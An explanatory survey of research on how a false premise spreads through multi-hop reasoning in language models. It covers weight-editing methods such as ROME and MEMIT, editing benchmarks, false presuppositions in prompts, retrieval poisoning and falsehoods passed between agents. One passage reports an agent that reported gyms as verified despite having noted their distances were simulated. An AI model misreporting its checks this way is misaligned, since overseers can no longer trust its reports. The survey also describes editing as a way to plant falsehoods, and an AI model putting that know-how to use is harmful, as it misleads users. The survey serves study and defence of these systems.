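# How one false premise spreads through multi-step reasoning in AI systems

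## What a corrupted premise is and how it enters a chain of inferences

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what text comes next. Chatbots run on language models, and so do AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. These systems often combine facts to reach a conclusion, then use that conclusion to reach another. If a claim near the start is false, later conclusions can be false too, even when every step of the reasoning is sound.

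A corrupted premise is a false statement that a system uses as a starting point for further inferences. It can come from an attacker, an outdated web page, a user's faulty memory or a mistake in the model's own working. Checking the inferences drawn from it may not expose it, because they may all be valid.

### Facts and hops

Researchers who study how facts depend on each other usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, for example (Lionel Messi, team, Inter Miami). Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, used this fact as an update for a model that still gave Messi's club as Paris Saint-Germain. Changing the club, they pointed out, also changes the league he plays in and perhaps his country of residence. To turn the example into a corrupted premise, put in a club Messi does not play for, such as Liverpool.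 His league then comes out as the Premier League, when the true answer is Major League Soccer. His mother stays the same whatever the club. (Cohen and colleagues make that last point with the musician Prince, whose mother does not change when an edit gives him a new sibling.)

A hop is one inference that uses the result of an earlier one, and a two-hop question needs two linked facts. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is a set of test questions, each built from a chain of facts in which the object of one fact is the subject of the next. "Which league does Messi play in?" joins (Messi, team, Liverpool) to (Liverpool, league, Premier League). Liverpool is the bridge entity, the item that connects the two facts. A question about the capital of the country where Messi's club plays needs a chain of three facts.

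A Liverpool player very probably lives in England, but nothing in the chain guarantees that country of residence. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) calls this the problem of many possible worlds. One changed fact is often compatible with several states of the world, and philosophers have no agreed way to choose among them. For example, if the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, it is unclear where the prime minister would live. A test of how far a falsehood spreads has to leave such conclusions out or score them separately.

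Cohen and colleagues defined the ripple effect of a change as the set of other facts that must change with it. When Messi's club changes, for example, the ripple effect includes the league he plays in but not who his mother is. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) uses "ripple effects" to mean nearly the opposite, the unintended changes that an edit causes in other facts, so anyone comparing results has to check which sense a paper uses.

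### Where the false club can sit

Training a model adjusts billions of numbers called weights. Parametric knowledge is the information a model can produce from its weights alone, without relying on information in the prompt, the text it receives as input. The false club may be in the weights because the training text contained it, or because somebody put it there. A knowledge edit deliberately changes one fact in a model's output; some methods alter a small part of the weights, and others just add text to the prompt. Synthetic document finetuning trains the model on many generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. In this example, they might be match reports and interviews about Messi's season at Liverpool.

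A falsehood in the weights spreads only if the model connects it to other facts, and models that had to answer immediately used to be poor at this. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a persistent gap in which models fail two-hop questions despite answering both single-hop questions correctly. The gap is closing quickly. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) allowed no written reasoning and found that GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop and 3.9% of three-hop questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% and 34%. In September 2026, Subramani used an informal set of 24 prompts in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* and estimated the limit at roughly four to five hops for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and two to three for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

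Both tests used true facts that the models had learned in ordinary training. Models combine facts added afterwards less readily. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B failed to combine two newly trained facts, but could combine a new fact with one they already had. The second result matters more for a corrupted premise, because the model only has to combine the planted fact about the club with a true fact it already has about which league Liverpool play in.

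A false premise most commonly enters through the prompt. A user may state outright that Messi played for Liverpool last season, or take it for granted by asking how many goals he scored for the club. Linguists call a claim that a question takes for granted a presupposition. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested models on CREPE, a collection of real questions from a Reddit forum, about a quarter of which rest on a false presupposition. The models answered those questions as fluently as the sound ones. Asking them directly whether the premise was true helped little. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave sound questions a mean soundness score of 0.93 and false-premise questions 0.84. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites earlier work on health questions in which models agreed with false claims more often when the question presupposed them more strongly.

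A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. It helps with long chains of inference because each written step becomes input for the next, so the model does not have to make every connection at once. This also lets errors spread. If the model writes early on that Messi's club is Liverpool, later steps can build on that error, even though neither the weights nor the user's question contained it.

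In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program fetches documents from a collection and places them in the prompt before the model answers. This keeps answers current without retraining, which is useful for subjects like football transfers. But one false page about Messi can affect every user whose question retrieves it.

Finally, several models can work on a task as agents that send each other messages. For example, one agent might look up Messi's club and another might plan a trip to his next home match. The planning agent receives the false answer "Liverpool", possibly with no information about where it came from. *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which falsehoods passed from deliberately edited models to unedited ones in conversation. The falsehoods lasted longer when the unedited models stored their chat histories and retrieved them later. A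 false fact can therefore start in one model's weights, reach another model in a message, and later return to that model as a retrieved document.

Except for the weights, all of these places are text in some model's prompt, and that text often doesn't show who wrote it or on what grounds. A provenance record supplies this information by logging where each claim came from and which later claims depend on it.

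### Hypotheticals, corrections and falsehoods

A system should sometimes use a premise that contradicts its parametric knowledge, so it cannot protect itself against corrupted premises by rejecting all such premises.

A user might ask, hypothetically, which league Messi would be in if he played for Liverpool. The right answer is the Premier League. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) explain that the model has to override one stored fact (Messi's club) while still using others (Liverpool's league). They found that some models ignored the premise and others followed the prompt blindly. On yes-or-no questions about causes, GPT-4o and GPT-5 were at least 90% accurate when the premise agreed with stored facts, but their accuracy fell to near 50%, the level of guessing, when it contradicted them.

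A correction calls for a more lasting change. A model whose training text ended in 2022 gives Messi's club as Paris Saint-Germain, and a prompt that gives it as Inter Miami is right. The model should accept the prompt's claim as fact. *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* describes the distinction logicians draw between revising a mistaken belief and updating one because the world has changed. After a transfer, it remains true that Messi played in Paris in 2022. If the model had been wrong about Paris from the start, it would have to give up that statement too.

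A system should reject a false premise unless someone has asked it to imagine that the premise is true. For example, if the system reads on a web page that Messi plays for Liverpool and is then asked which league he plays in, it should still answer Major League Soccer.

The wording can be identical in all three cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what the user wants, when the claim dates from and how reliable its source is. Tests of knowledge editing mostly leave out that information. Hase and colleagues give the example of an edit that places Seattle's Space Needle in London, with no source and no surrounding conversation, and they object that the tests do not distinguish updates a model should accept from false ones it should resist. Cohen and colleagues' test set holds 2,000 recent real facts and 2,000 invented ones, and Zhong and colleagues have one set of real-world updates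 and another of counterfactual edits. Both teams keep the two kinds apart but score them by the same rule, counting the model as right if it follows the edit.

Models do not reliably tell these cases apart on their own. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, put wrong equations into mathematics questions and found that, by default, models treated them much as they did when explicitly told to follow everything in the input. They attribute this to developers training models to follow instructions, since a user's false statement can pass for an instruction. Making models more suspicious can also do harm, because weak checking of presuppositions degrades performance on general question answering, according to *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026).

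### Reach, over-reach, repair and masking

If the false club entered the chain by one of these routes and the system should have rejected it, how much damage it does depends on which questions come next.

| Question | Linked facts | True answer | Answer that follows from Liverpool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which league does Messi play in? | 2 | Major League Soccer | Premier League |
| What colour are his club's home shirts? | 2 | Pink | Red |
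| What is the capital of the country where his club plays? | 3 | Washington | London |
| What language do most people speak in that country? | 3 | English | English |
| Who is Messi's mother? | 1 (the club plays no part) | Celia Cuccittini | Celia Cuccittini |

Reach is the share of premise-dependent conclusions that come out false because of the premise, reported by number of hops. Repeating that Messi plays for Liverpool does not count, since that is the premise itself. Over-reach is change in conclusions that do not depend on the premise. For example, the system might now give Messi a different mother or an English birthplace, though the premise implies neither.

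Repair happens when a later step rejects or corrects the false premise, so that the conclusions after it are sound. For example, a model might write that the document lists Liverpool as Messi's club, but that he plays for Inter Miami, so the league is Major League Soccer. Any wrong conclusions the system passed on before the repair stay wrong.

Masking, which is harder to see, occurs when a conclusion drawn from a false premise is still correct because the true and false values lead to the same answer, as with the language question. Suppose the system answers Premier League, red, London and English. All four answers depend on the false club, but reach is 100% at two hops and 50% at three. Someone looking at those two figures might conclude that the error fades with distance, even though the system has corrected nothing.

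Zhong and colleagues keep an invented edit only if it changes the final answer, which removes masking from that part of their benchmark. Ordinary use has no such filter, so the false club stays hidden behind a correct answer until it changes the answer to another question. Inspecting the intermediate steps can reveal it. *PokeMQA* (2023), a method for answering multi-hop questions after an edit, includes a stricter score that counts a question as solved only if every intermediate answer is right, so a correct answer reached through the wrong club fails.

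### One score, two readings

Much of the evidence on how false facts spread comes from research on knowledge editing, in which an engineer changes a fact in a model and hopes that everything depending on it will change too. If the edited model names Messi's new club but still gives his old league, the edit has failed. Researchers therefore count a high rate of propagation as a success, though the same rate is a failure for someone worried about planted falsehoods.

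Evidence from model editing applies here because most of the edits tested are false. Hase and colleagues observe that almost all evaluations of editing measure how well a method turns true outputs into false ones. In effect, testers plant a statement they know is false so that they can follow its spread. Youssef and colleagues conclude that an attacker would want the same qualities that testers look for in a good edit, which works, carries over to similar questions and leaves unrelated facts alone.

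*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) takes data from both Cohen's and Zhong's benchmarks and relabels the editing scores, so that the success rate of an edit becomes the effectiveness of an attack. With the PokeMQA method, the planted facts carried through to the final answer on 63% of multi-hop questions for GPT-3.5-turbo and 70% for DeepSeek-R1. Mao and colleagues suggest that stronger reasoning may help planted facts carry through, but the choice of method made far more difference. A simpler way of putting the edit in the prompt gave 27% and 29% on the same two models.

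The two readings are not exact opposites, because a falsehood that fails to propagate can still make the model lose a correct answer. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures of ROME, a method that edits weights, on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. In 20.5% of them the model kept its original answer. In 45% it declined to answer, with text such as "unknown", and in the remaining 34.5% it gave some other wrong answer or unrelated text. For someone editing a model, all of these count as failures to propagate. But where the model had the answer right before the edit, the new errors are also effects of the false premise, so a propagation score from an editing paper is better read as a lower bound on the premise's reach than as a measure of it.

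## What decides how far an error travels

How far a false premise spreads depends mainly on how often later steps correct it and how many conclusions rest on each claim. A toy model with invented numbers illustrates how these two factors combine.

### A chain and a tree

In a simple chain, each conclusion rests only on the one before. For example, Messi's club determines his league, the league determines which broadcaster shows his matches, and the broadcaster determines which subscription a fan should buy. If the chain starts from a false premise and every step has the same probability r of repairing it, whatever happened earlier, the error survives k steps with probability (1 − r)^k. After five steps, 59% of chains still carry the error if r is 0.1, compared with 3% if r is 0.5.

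Most claims support more than one conclusion, so the chain becomes a tree. Let b be the number of conclusions that rest directly on each claim, and m the probability that an unrepaired conclusion is still correct because of masking. Each false claim then produces b(1 − r)(1 − m) false conclusions on average. The expected number of false conclusions at each level of the tree grows with depth if this product is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

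If b = 3, r = 0.4 and m = 0.2, then b(1 − r)(1 − m) = 3 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.44. On average, the first level then holds 1.4 false conclusions and the fifth holds 6.2, with about 17 across all five. But the fifth level has 243 conclusions, so reach, the share that are false, falls from 48% at the first level to 2.5%, while the number of false conclusions more than quadruples. Raising r to 0.7 lowers the product to 0.72, which keeps the expected total below 2.6 however deep the tree goes. These are averages, and even at 1.44 the falsehood dies out about 28% of the time because early repairs cut off whole branches.

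When a false premise leads to a true conclusion, the error stops spreading along that branch only if later steps use that conclusion alone. For example, a system that wrongly believes Messi plays for Liverpool will still correctly conclude that people around his club speak English. But if a later step uses the club to find the country's capital, it will wrongly answer London. A similar threshold applies when agents pass claims to each other, but it depends on the number of recipients instead of the number of conclusions.

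### Inherited errors and fresh ones

An inherited error is a false conclusion reached from a false premise by a sound step. A fresh error is a new mistake in the step itself. If each step has an independent probability e of a fresh error, the chance of at least one in k steps is 1 − (1 − e)^k. If e is 0.01, that chance passes 50% at 69 steps, as Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*.

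Researchers sometimes describe this curve as propagation. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) attributes it to small errors that grow "as they propagate through the chain", but its formula multiplies the steps' chances of success and has no term for what happens after an error. A quiz of twenty unrelated questions that requires full marks to pass would give the same curve, even though a wrong answer to one question wouldn't affect the others. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) also bases its law of exponentially falling accuracy on the idea that accuracy on two independent questions combined is the product of the accuracies on each.

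The formula applies to a real chain only under the further assumption that the final answer is right if and only if every step is right, which *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states explicitly. This assumes that errors are never repaired or masked. A fall in accuracy over more steps isn't evidence for that assumption, because systems with and without repair can reach the same accuracy. A system with a per-step error rate of e = 0.02 and no repair is right about 82% of the time after ten steps, and so is one with e = 0.11 and a per-step repair rate of r = 0.5. Yet a planted falsehood always survives ten steps in the first system and survives only about once in a thousand times in the second.

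These two systems would diverge on longer chains, because the first's accuracy keeps falling towards zero while the second's levels off at 82%. *Faith and Fate* (2023) proves more generally that if a model errs with probability ε at each step and recovers with probability at most c, its accuracy cannot level off above c/(c + ε) as chains get longer. According to the paper, c should be tiny when a model can recover only by luck.

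Distinguishing inherited errors from new ones in reasoning chains of ordinary length requires data on each step. *Faith and Fate* compared each intermediate value in a model's working with the correct one. It counted a value computed wrongly from correct inputs as a local error, and a value computed correctly from wrong inputs as a propagation error. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones in GPT-4 and a specially trained GPT-3, which is direct evidence of inheritance, though only for 2023 models on multiplication and puzzles. Even among correct products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, 82.3% had at least one error in the working, which the paper attributes to memorised answers.

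*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) made a similar separation with newer models and 967 four-step questions, each with four answer options. One question asks which political party in the home country of *Candida*'s author was founded a certain number of years before 1968, where the number is how many different three-member committees can be formed from seven people. The author is Shaw, the country is Ireland, the number is 35, and the party is Fine Gael, founded in 1933. A model that miscounts the committees as 42 gets 1926 and answers Fianna Fáil, which is an inherited error. A model that miscounts them as 36 gets 1932, when none of the four listed parties was founded, and may well choose the correct answer, Fine Gael, because its founding date is nearest.

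Gu and colleagues tested models on each step both with the correct answers to earlier steps supplied and with the models' own answers carried forward. Without written reasoning, models got the fourth step wrong 33.0% of the time when they relied on their own answers, 4.7 points more than when they had the correct ones. Errors carried over from earlier steps therefore account for about a seventh of the failures at that step, and the rest come from the difficulty of the step itself.

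Even 4.7 points is too small for every earlier error to have caused a failure at the fourth step. If each had ruined a fourth step that would otherwise have succeeded, at most about 7% of the chains could have contained one. But GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each missed between 9% and 15% of the questions at each of the first three steps. Some of those wrong answers probably did no harm, as with the miscount of 36, and others probably occurred on questions where the model would have failed the fourth step anyway.

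### Where the independence assumption fails

The toy model assumes that errors at different steps are independent and equally likely. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studied tasks that require a model to track an exact state through a series of operations, and found that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely and that errors become more frequent with depth. GPT-4o solved 78% of permutation puzzles that needed ten operations. If its error rate had stayed constant, it would have solved 47% of those that needed thirty, but it solved 34%.

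An error can make a model's later steps less reliable, in addition to giving them a false starting point. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having models keep a running sum over many turns and replacing a chosen share of the earlier totals with wrong ones. An update counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more wrong totals the history contained, the more new mistakes the models made at turn 100, and larger models did no better in this respect. Because the researchers chose how many totals were wrong, differences in problem difficulty could not explain the increase. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect.

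New errors also cluster by type. Li, Li and colleagues (2026; *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*) gave four small open models seven tasks that can be lengthened without changing the skill involved. Accuracy fell as the chains grew, mostly because one or two kinds of mistake became more common while the others stayed fairly flat. In a task with 50 actions to track, 78.6% of the errors came from recalling the wrong name. The study classifies each failed chain by its first error, so it explains where falsehoods start in long chains but not how far they spread. The results suggest that a single average e describes such chains poorly, because a few error-prone operations account for most of the risk.

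Repairs cluster as well, and this affects the forecast more. A model that lacks the information about Messi's club at step one will still lack it at step five. Suppose r is 0.9 for half of all falsehoods and 0.1 for the other half. The average is still 0.5, but the falsehood survives five steps in 30% of chains, ten times what the simple formula predicts. Nearly all the surviving falsehoods come from the half where r is 0.1, which the system was unlikely to repair at any step.

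### What makes repair possible

Repair requires redundancy, meaning that the system can consult something else that determines the right value. Suppose a system's only information about an obscure player is one false record. The conclusions it draws from that record will all agree with each other, and everything it can see would look the same if the record were true. More reasoning can't separate the two cases, so r is zero apart from luck. For Messi, the system can check many sources, including parametric knowledge, other web pages and fixture lists. These have to be independent, since ten pages that copied one false report provide no more evidence than the report itself. If two sources disagree, the system can tell only that at least one is wrong, and it may need a third to settle which.

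In the Omanic results, written reasoning helped models combine facts they had but did not make up for facts they lacked. When models could answer all four parts of a question separately, they got the whole question right only about 60% of the time without written reasoning, and writing out the steps raised accuracy by 21.9 points. When they got three of the parts wrong, writing out the steps lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, though those questions may also be harder in other ways.

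Asking a model to review its answer does not, by itself, give it new evidence. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, five models without extended reasoning reviewed their own answers with no outside check and made 342 answers worse and 233 better. The successful reviews mostly caught wrong formulas, miscalculations and conceptual errors, which a model can sometimes find by working through the question again.

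Redundancy helps only if the system acts on it. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents, and in 72% of them something contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on the contradiction. Some agents acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, one checker noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. The sample contains only failed runs, so it excludes those in which an agent noticed the contradiction and recovered, and the 88% figure does not estimate how often repair fails in general. The researchers checked by hand the 11 cases in which Claude placed the error later than human labellers had, and they plan a broader human check next.

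Li and colleagues found that when a model wrote a wrong word, signals for the right one were often still present and competing with it. Switching off a single attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, could often restore the right word. Combining this method with a simple uncertainty detector raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 41.7% to 48.5%. When the researchers told the system exactly where the errors were, accuracy reached 61.3%. Much of the difficulty was therefore in detecting the errors.

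Repair also has to come before an error becomes irreversible. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which, at each step, a run has a 3% chance of going wrong and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of becoming irreversible. Raising the chance of repair from zero to 25% increases the share of runs that avoid irreversible failure over 100 steps from about 10% to about 60%.

### The weakest link and its exception

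*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to find mistakes in reasoning on the principle that a chain is correct if and only if every step is correct. In the toy model, this means setting both r and m to zero. The principle suits the search for a first mistake, but it is too pessimistic for predicting final answers because, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge, models sometimes reach the right answer through flawed reasoning.

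The principle also leaves open how to mark a step that reasons soundly from a false premise, such as the step from Liverpool to the Premier League. Sinha and colleagues' scoring would count it as correct. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, would mark it wrong because it builds on the earlier error, but would accept a step that merely repeated the error. Jia and colleagues label everything up to a given point as either free of error or not, which avoids judging such steps on their own. Step error rates from these studies are not comparable, because some include inherited errors and others leave them out.

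Chains that backtrack are the main exception to the weakest-link principle. If a model writes that Messi plays for Liverpool and later withdraws the claim, the chain contains a false step, but the final answer can still be sound. Jia and colleagues propose drawing the claims as a graph, with arrows from premises to conclusions, and judging only the claims that the model has not withdrawn. They describe this extension but do not test it.

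On that view, if the model gives up Liverpool but leaves the Premier League subscription in its plan, the graph still contains a false conclusion that now has no support. Agents also often make the opposite mistake. In 34 of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, some response followed the error, usually a retry or a new plan. None fully removed it, and typically the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it.

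## A false fact edited into a model's weights

Researchers can follow a false fact most closely when they edit it into a model's weights, because they know exactly what they changed and how the model answered before. They usually use a locate-and-edit method, which finds the weights that supply a fact and alters them. These methods need access to the weights, so nearly all the evidence comes from small open models released between 2019 and 2024. In those models, editing in a false fact often failed to change the conclusions that depended on it, and often changed answers that had nothing to do with it.

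### How ROME changes one association

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, each token (a word or part of a word) has a list of numbers called its hidden state. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then updates each token's hidden state separately. Researchers often treat the MLP as a lookup table. Its last weight matrix, W, takes in one list of numbers, the key, and returns another, the value. At the last token of "Lionel Messi", the key identifies Messi and the value adds facts about him, such as his club.

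ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, rewrites one entry of this table in one layer. Making Messi's club Liverpool takes three steps:

1. Run the model on several texts that contain Messi's name and average the keys at the end of the name. Call the result k*.
2. Search for a value, v*, that makes the model complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Liverpool".
3. Change W so that it returns v* for k*, while changing its output for other keys as little as possible.

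He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, give the last step as a formula, in which C is a matrix that records how keys vary across ordinary text:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The new matrix, Ŵ, returns exactly v* for k*. For any other key k, the output moves by Λ times the number k*ᵀC⁻¹k, which measures how much the two keys overlap. The effect of the edit on another input therefore depends on how similarly the model represents that input and the edited one, and the formula has no term for whether one fact implies another. The edited model will name the Premier League as Messi's league only if it looks up his club through the altered matrix and then combines the result with what it already stores about Liverpool.

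The edit is also tied to Messi's name. A question that starts from Liverpool, such as who plays for the club, produces a different key and may not trigger the edit. He et al. cite earlier work in which ROME edits often failed to carry over to the reversed form of the fact.

Two other methods appear in most of the experiments. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. MEND trains a second network to turn an ordinary training update into a local edit.

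### The ripple set and the six RippleEdits tests

Cohen and colleagues define the ripple effect of an edit δ as the set R(δ) of all other facts that the model must add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. They call the size of this set the edit's severity. Moving Rome from Italy to France is a severe edit because it also changes the country of the Colosseum, the language people speak in Rome and much else. Giving the musician Prince another sibling changes far fewer facts.

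Nobody can list the whole ripple set of a well-known subject, so Cohen and colleagues' benchmark, RippleEdits, samples facts within two hops of the edit. The table shows its six tests for an edit that gives Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | Question after the edit | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince, because siblinghood runs both ways |
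| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Carminowe's profession joins the list |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe joins the list, because Prince founded the label |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe joins the list, because this is Prince's full name |
| Preservation | Who else is Prince's sibling? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
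| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

Logical generalisation and the two compositionality tests check whether the edit carries over to facts that follow from it. Subject aliasing only checks whether the model gives the planted fact when the subject is called by another name. Preservation and relation specificity check whether the edit changed facts it should have left alone.

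The researchers generated the questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, using hand-written rules for 54 relations. They scored the model only after successful edits, and only on questions for which it had produced the required facts before the edit.

### What the 2023 scores hid

In 2023, the weight-editing methods averaged between 38 and 66 out of 100 on RippleEdits, depending on the model and the set of facts. Those averages overstate how well the methods handle the consequences of an edit. MEMIT averaged 49.6 on GPT-2 XL for edits to popular entities, but that average includes perfect scores for aliasing and preservation. On the three tests of consequences, it scored 6.7, 45.2 and 21.2, an average of 24.4.

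Its score for relation specificity in the same run was 24.3, so it disturbed about three-quarters of the facts it should have left unchanged. Averaged over all three sets of facts, ROME, MEMIT and MEND kept between 34% and 39% of such facts intact on GPT-2 XL, and none of them scored above 40% on any of the three tests of consequences. So in that model, a planted fact was more likely to disturb an unrelated fact about the same subject than to produce a conclusion that followed from it.

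Some of the apparent propagation is also repetition. In the second compositionality test, the right answer is the planted name, so a model that has merely become prone to saying "Nicholas Carminowe" will pass. *PropMEND* (2025), which trains a network to produce edits that propagate, found that 31.9% of the propagation questions in its RippleEdits test set had answers that appeared word for word in the edit. The paper reports those questions separately.

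Cohen and colleagues got better results by leaving the weights unchanged and opening the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On average this beat ROME by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and by more than 10 on the larger GPT-NeoX. This is probably because attention can draw on a sentence in the prompt at every layer and from every later token, whereas an edit works only where the model uses the altered matrix. But Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *RIPPLECOT* that with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the "Imagine that" prompt scored 26.1% on RippleEdits against 48.4% for ROME. On MQuAKE, the prompt scored 67.2% and ROME 18.1%.

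The subject of the edit made an even larger difference. ROME scored 53.8 for logical generalisation when it edited random entities in GPT-J, but 5.5 when it edited popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that severity explains the gap, since Wikidata holds an average of 115 facts about each popular subject and 13 about each random one. If they are right, a falsehood about a famous person must override more stored facts before the model's answers consistently reflect its consequences. But the two sets also contain different mixes of relations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of popularity.

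Most of ROME's failures on LLaMA were wrong changes rather than unchanged answers, and this was typical. Cohen and colleagues sampled failures from six combinations of model and method, and in each one at least 68% were wrong changes, counting abstentions such as "unknown". On LLaMA, abstentions made up 71% of the failures when the false fact came from an "Imagine that" prompt, compared with 45% when it came from a ROME edit. For someone worried about planted falsehoods, an abstention is less harmful than a confident wrong answer.

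Newer models still have this weakness. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) mainly concerns models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right, but it also used MEMIT to make 100 RippleEdits changes to popular entities in two conventional models, LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5. The edits succeeded in 44% of cases on LLaMA-3 and 99% on Qwen2.5. Among the successful edits, logical generalisation was 19% on LLaMA-3 and 6% on Qwen2.5. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalisation the hardest category and uses explicit logical rules to pass an edit on to related facts. With such a method, people choose the consequences in advance, so the model does not have to infer them.

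### Chains of two to four facts

MQuAKE tests longer chains than RippleEdits does. Zhong and colleagues built it from chains of two, three or four Wikidata facts, keeping only those in which GPT-J could recall every fact separately. For each chain, they replaced one to four facts with invented ones and had ChatGPT write three versions of a question about the chain. A model passes if it answers any of the three correctly.

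One question is which city has the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator. The true answer is Emeryville, because Andrew Stanton created the film and his employer, Pixar, is based there. Two edits make James Watt the film's creator and place his employer, the University of Glasgow, in Beijing, so the expected answer becomes Beijing.

After MEMIT edited GPT-J, the model recalled 96.2% of the planted facts but answered only 7.0% of the multi-hop questions consistently with them. Before the edits, it answered 40.5% of the same questions correctly. With ROME and MEND, the multi-hop figures were 7.4% and 8.0%.

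Even these low figures probably overstate how often the planted facts produced the answers. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-J gave the "edited" answer 7.7% of the time even when nobody had edited it, presumably because some wrong guesses matched. The comparison is rough, because the benchmark's questions have changed since its release, but it suggests that planted facts contributed very little when the model answered without writing out its reasoning. In the paper's own test, a newer editing method, PMET, raised the figure only to 11.2%.

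Written reasoning helped the falsehood spread. When Zhong and colleagues had GPT-J write out its steps, ROME's score rose from 7.4% to 19.9%. Each step then asks for one fact by name, which is how the editing method planted it. The gain was mostly on two-hop questions, as these results with written reasoning show:

| GPT-J with written reasoning | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing, original answers | 39.5% | 31.1% | 52.4% |
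| After ROME, new answers | 37.3% | 10.0% | 7.7% |
| After MEMIT, new answers | 23.3% | 4.7% | 5.1% |
| After MEND, new answers | 11.3% | 13.4% | 9.6% |

ROME's and MEMIT's scores fall as chains get longer, but this does not simply show a single falsehood decaying over distance. Longer chains also contain more edits, about 1.5 on average at two hops, 1.9 at three and 3.1 at four, and the model may need all of them to reach the expected answer. The extra edits can hardly explain ROME's fall between two and three hops, since its overall score was no lower with two edits than with one, but they may explain much of the drop at four hops. MEND's scores barely fell with length, so these results do not establish a general rate of decay.

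Edits worked less well when many were made at once. When GPT-J wrote out its reasoning, its score after MEMIT editing fell from 11.8% with the edits made for one question at a time to 5.4% with the edits for all 3,000 questions made together.

Older results for large batches of edits are less reliable because the answer key contained errors. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *DeepEdit* that edits for other questions made the expected answers to 998 of the original 3,000 questions wrong. For example, one question's edit might make Seattle the capital of the United States, while another question expects Washington. With both questions' edits in force, a model that follows them faithfully gets the second question wrong. Tests that edit for one question at a time, including all those in the table, are unaffected. Zhong and colleagues corrected the set in September 2024, and MEMIT's fall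 from 11.8% to 5.4% was measured on the corrected version. *DeepEdit* supplies its own cleaned set of 2,002 questions, so results for large batches are comparable only if they use the same version.

### Which facts move with the edit

A model's weights store facts in overlapping form, so editing one fact can change others. In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to predict which facts an edit would affect. For each fact, they computed a gradient, which measures how quickly the probability of the answer rises as each weight increases. They then took the cosine of the angle between the gradients of two facts. A value of 1 means the same small change to the weights makes both answers more probable, and 0 means a change that makes one answer more probable does not affect the other.

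Qin and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with ROME and MEMIT, and found that this similarity correlated strongly with how well an edit carried over to a related fact. The highest Pearson correlation was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The result fits ROME's formula, because the gradient for one weight matrix and one token is the product of the incoming key and an error signal, so the similarity between two gradients also depends partly on how much their keys overlap.

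The models often represented facts similarly even when logic required different answers. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients of the statement and its negation were very similar, so raising the probability of "Syria" for one raised it for the other. An edited model might also output "Syria" when asked what language DiCaprio speaks, although the answer that follows from the edit is Arabic. Edits could also fail to spread to questions they should have changed. An edit made in English to Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, often had no effect on the same question in Chinese, and the gradient similarity between the two versions was close to zero.

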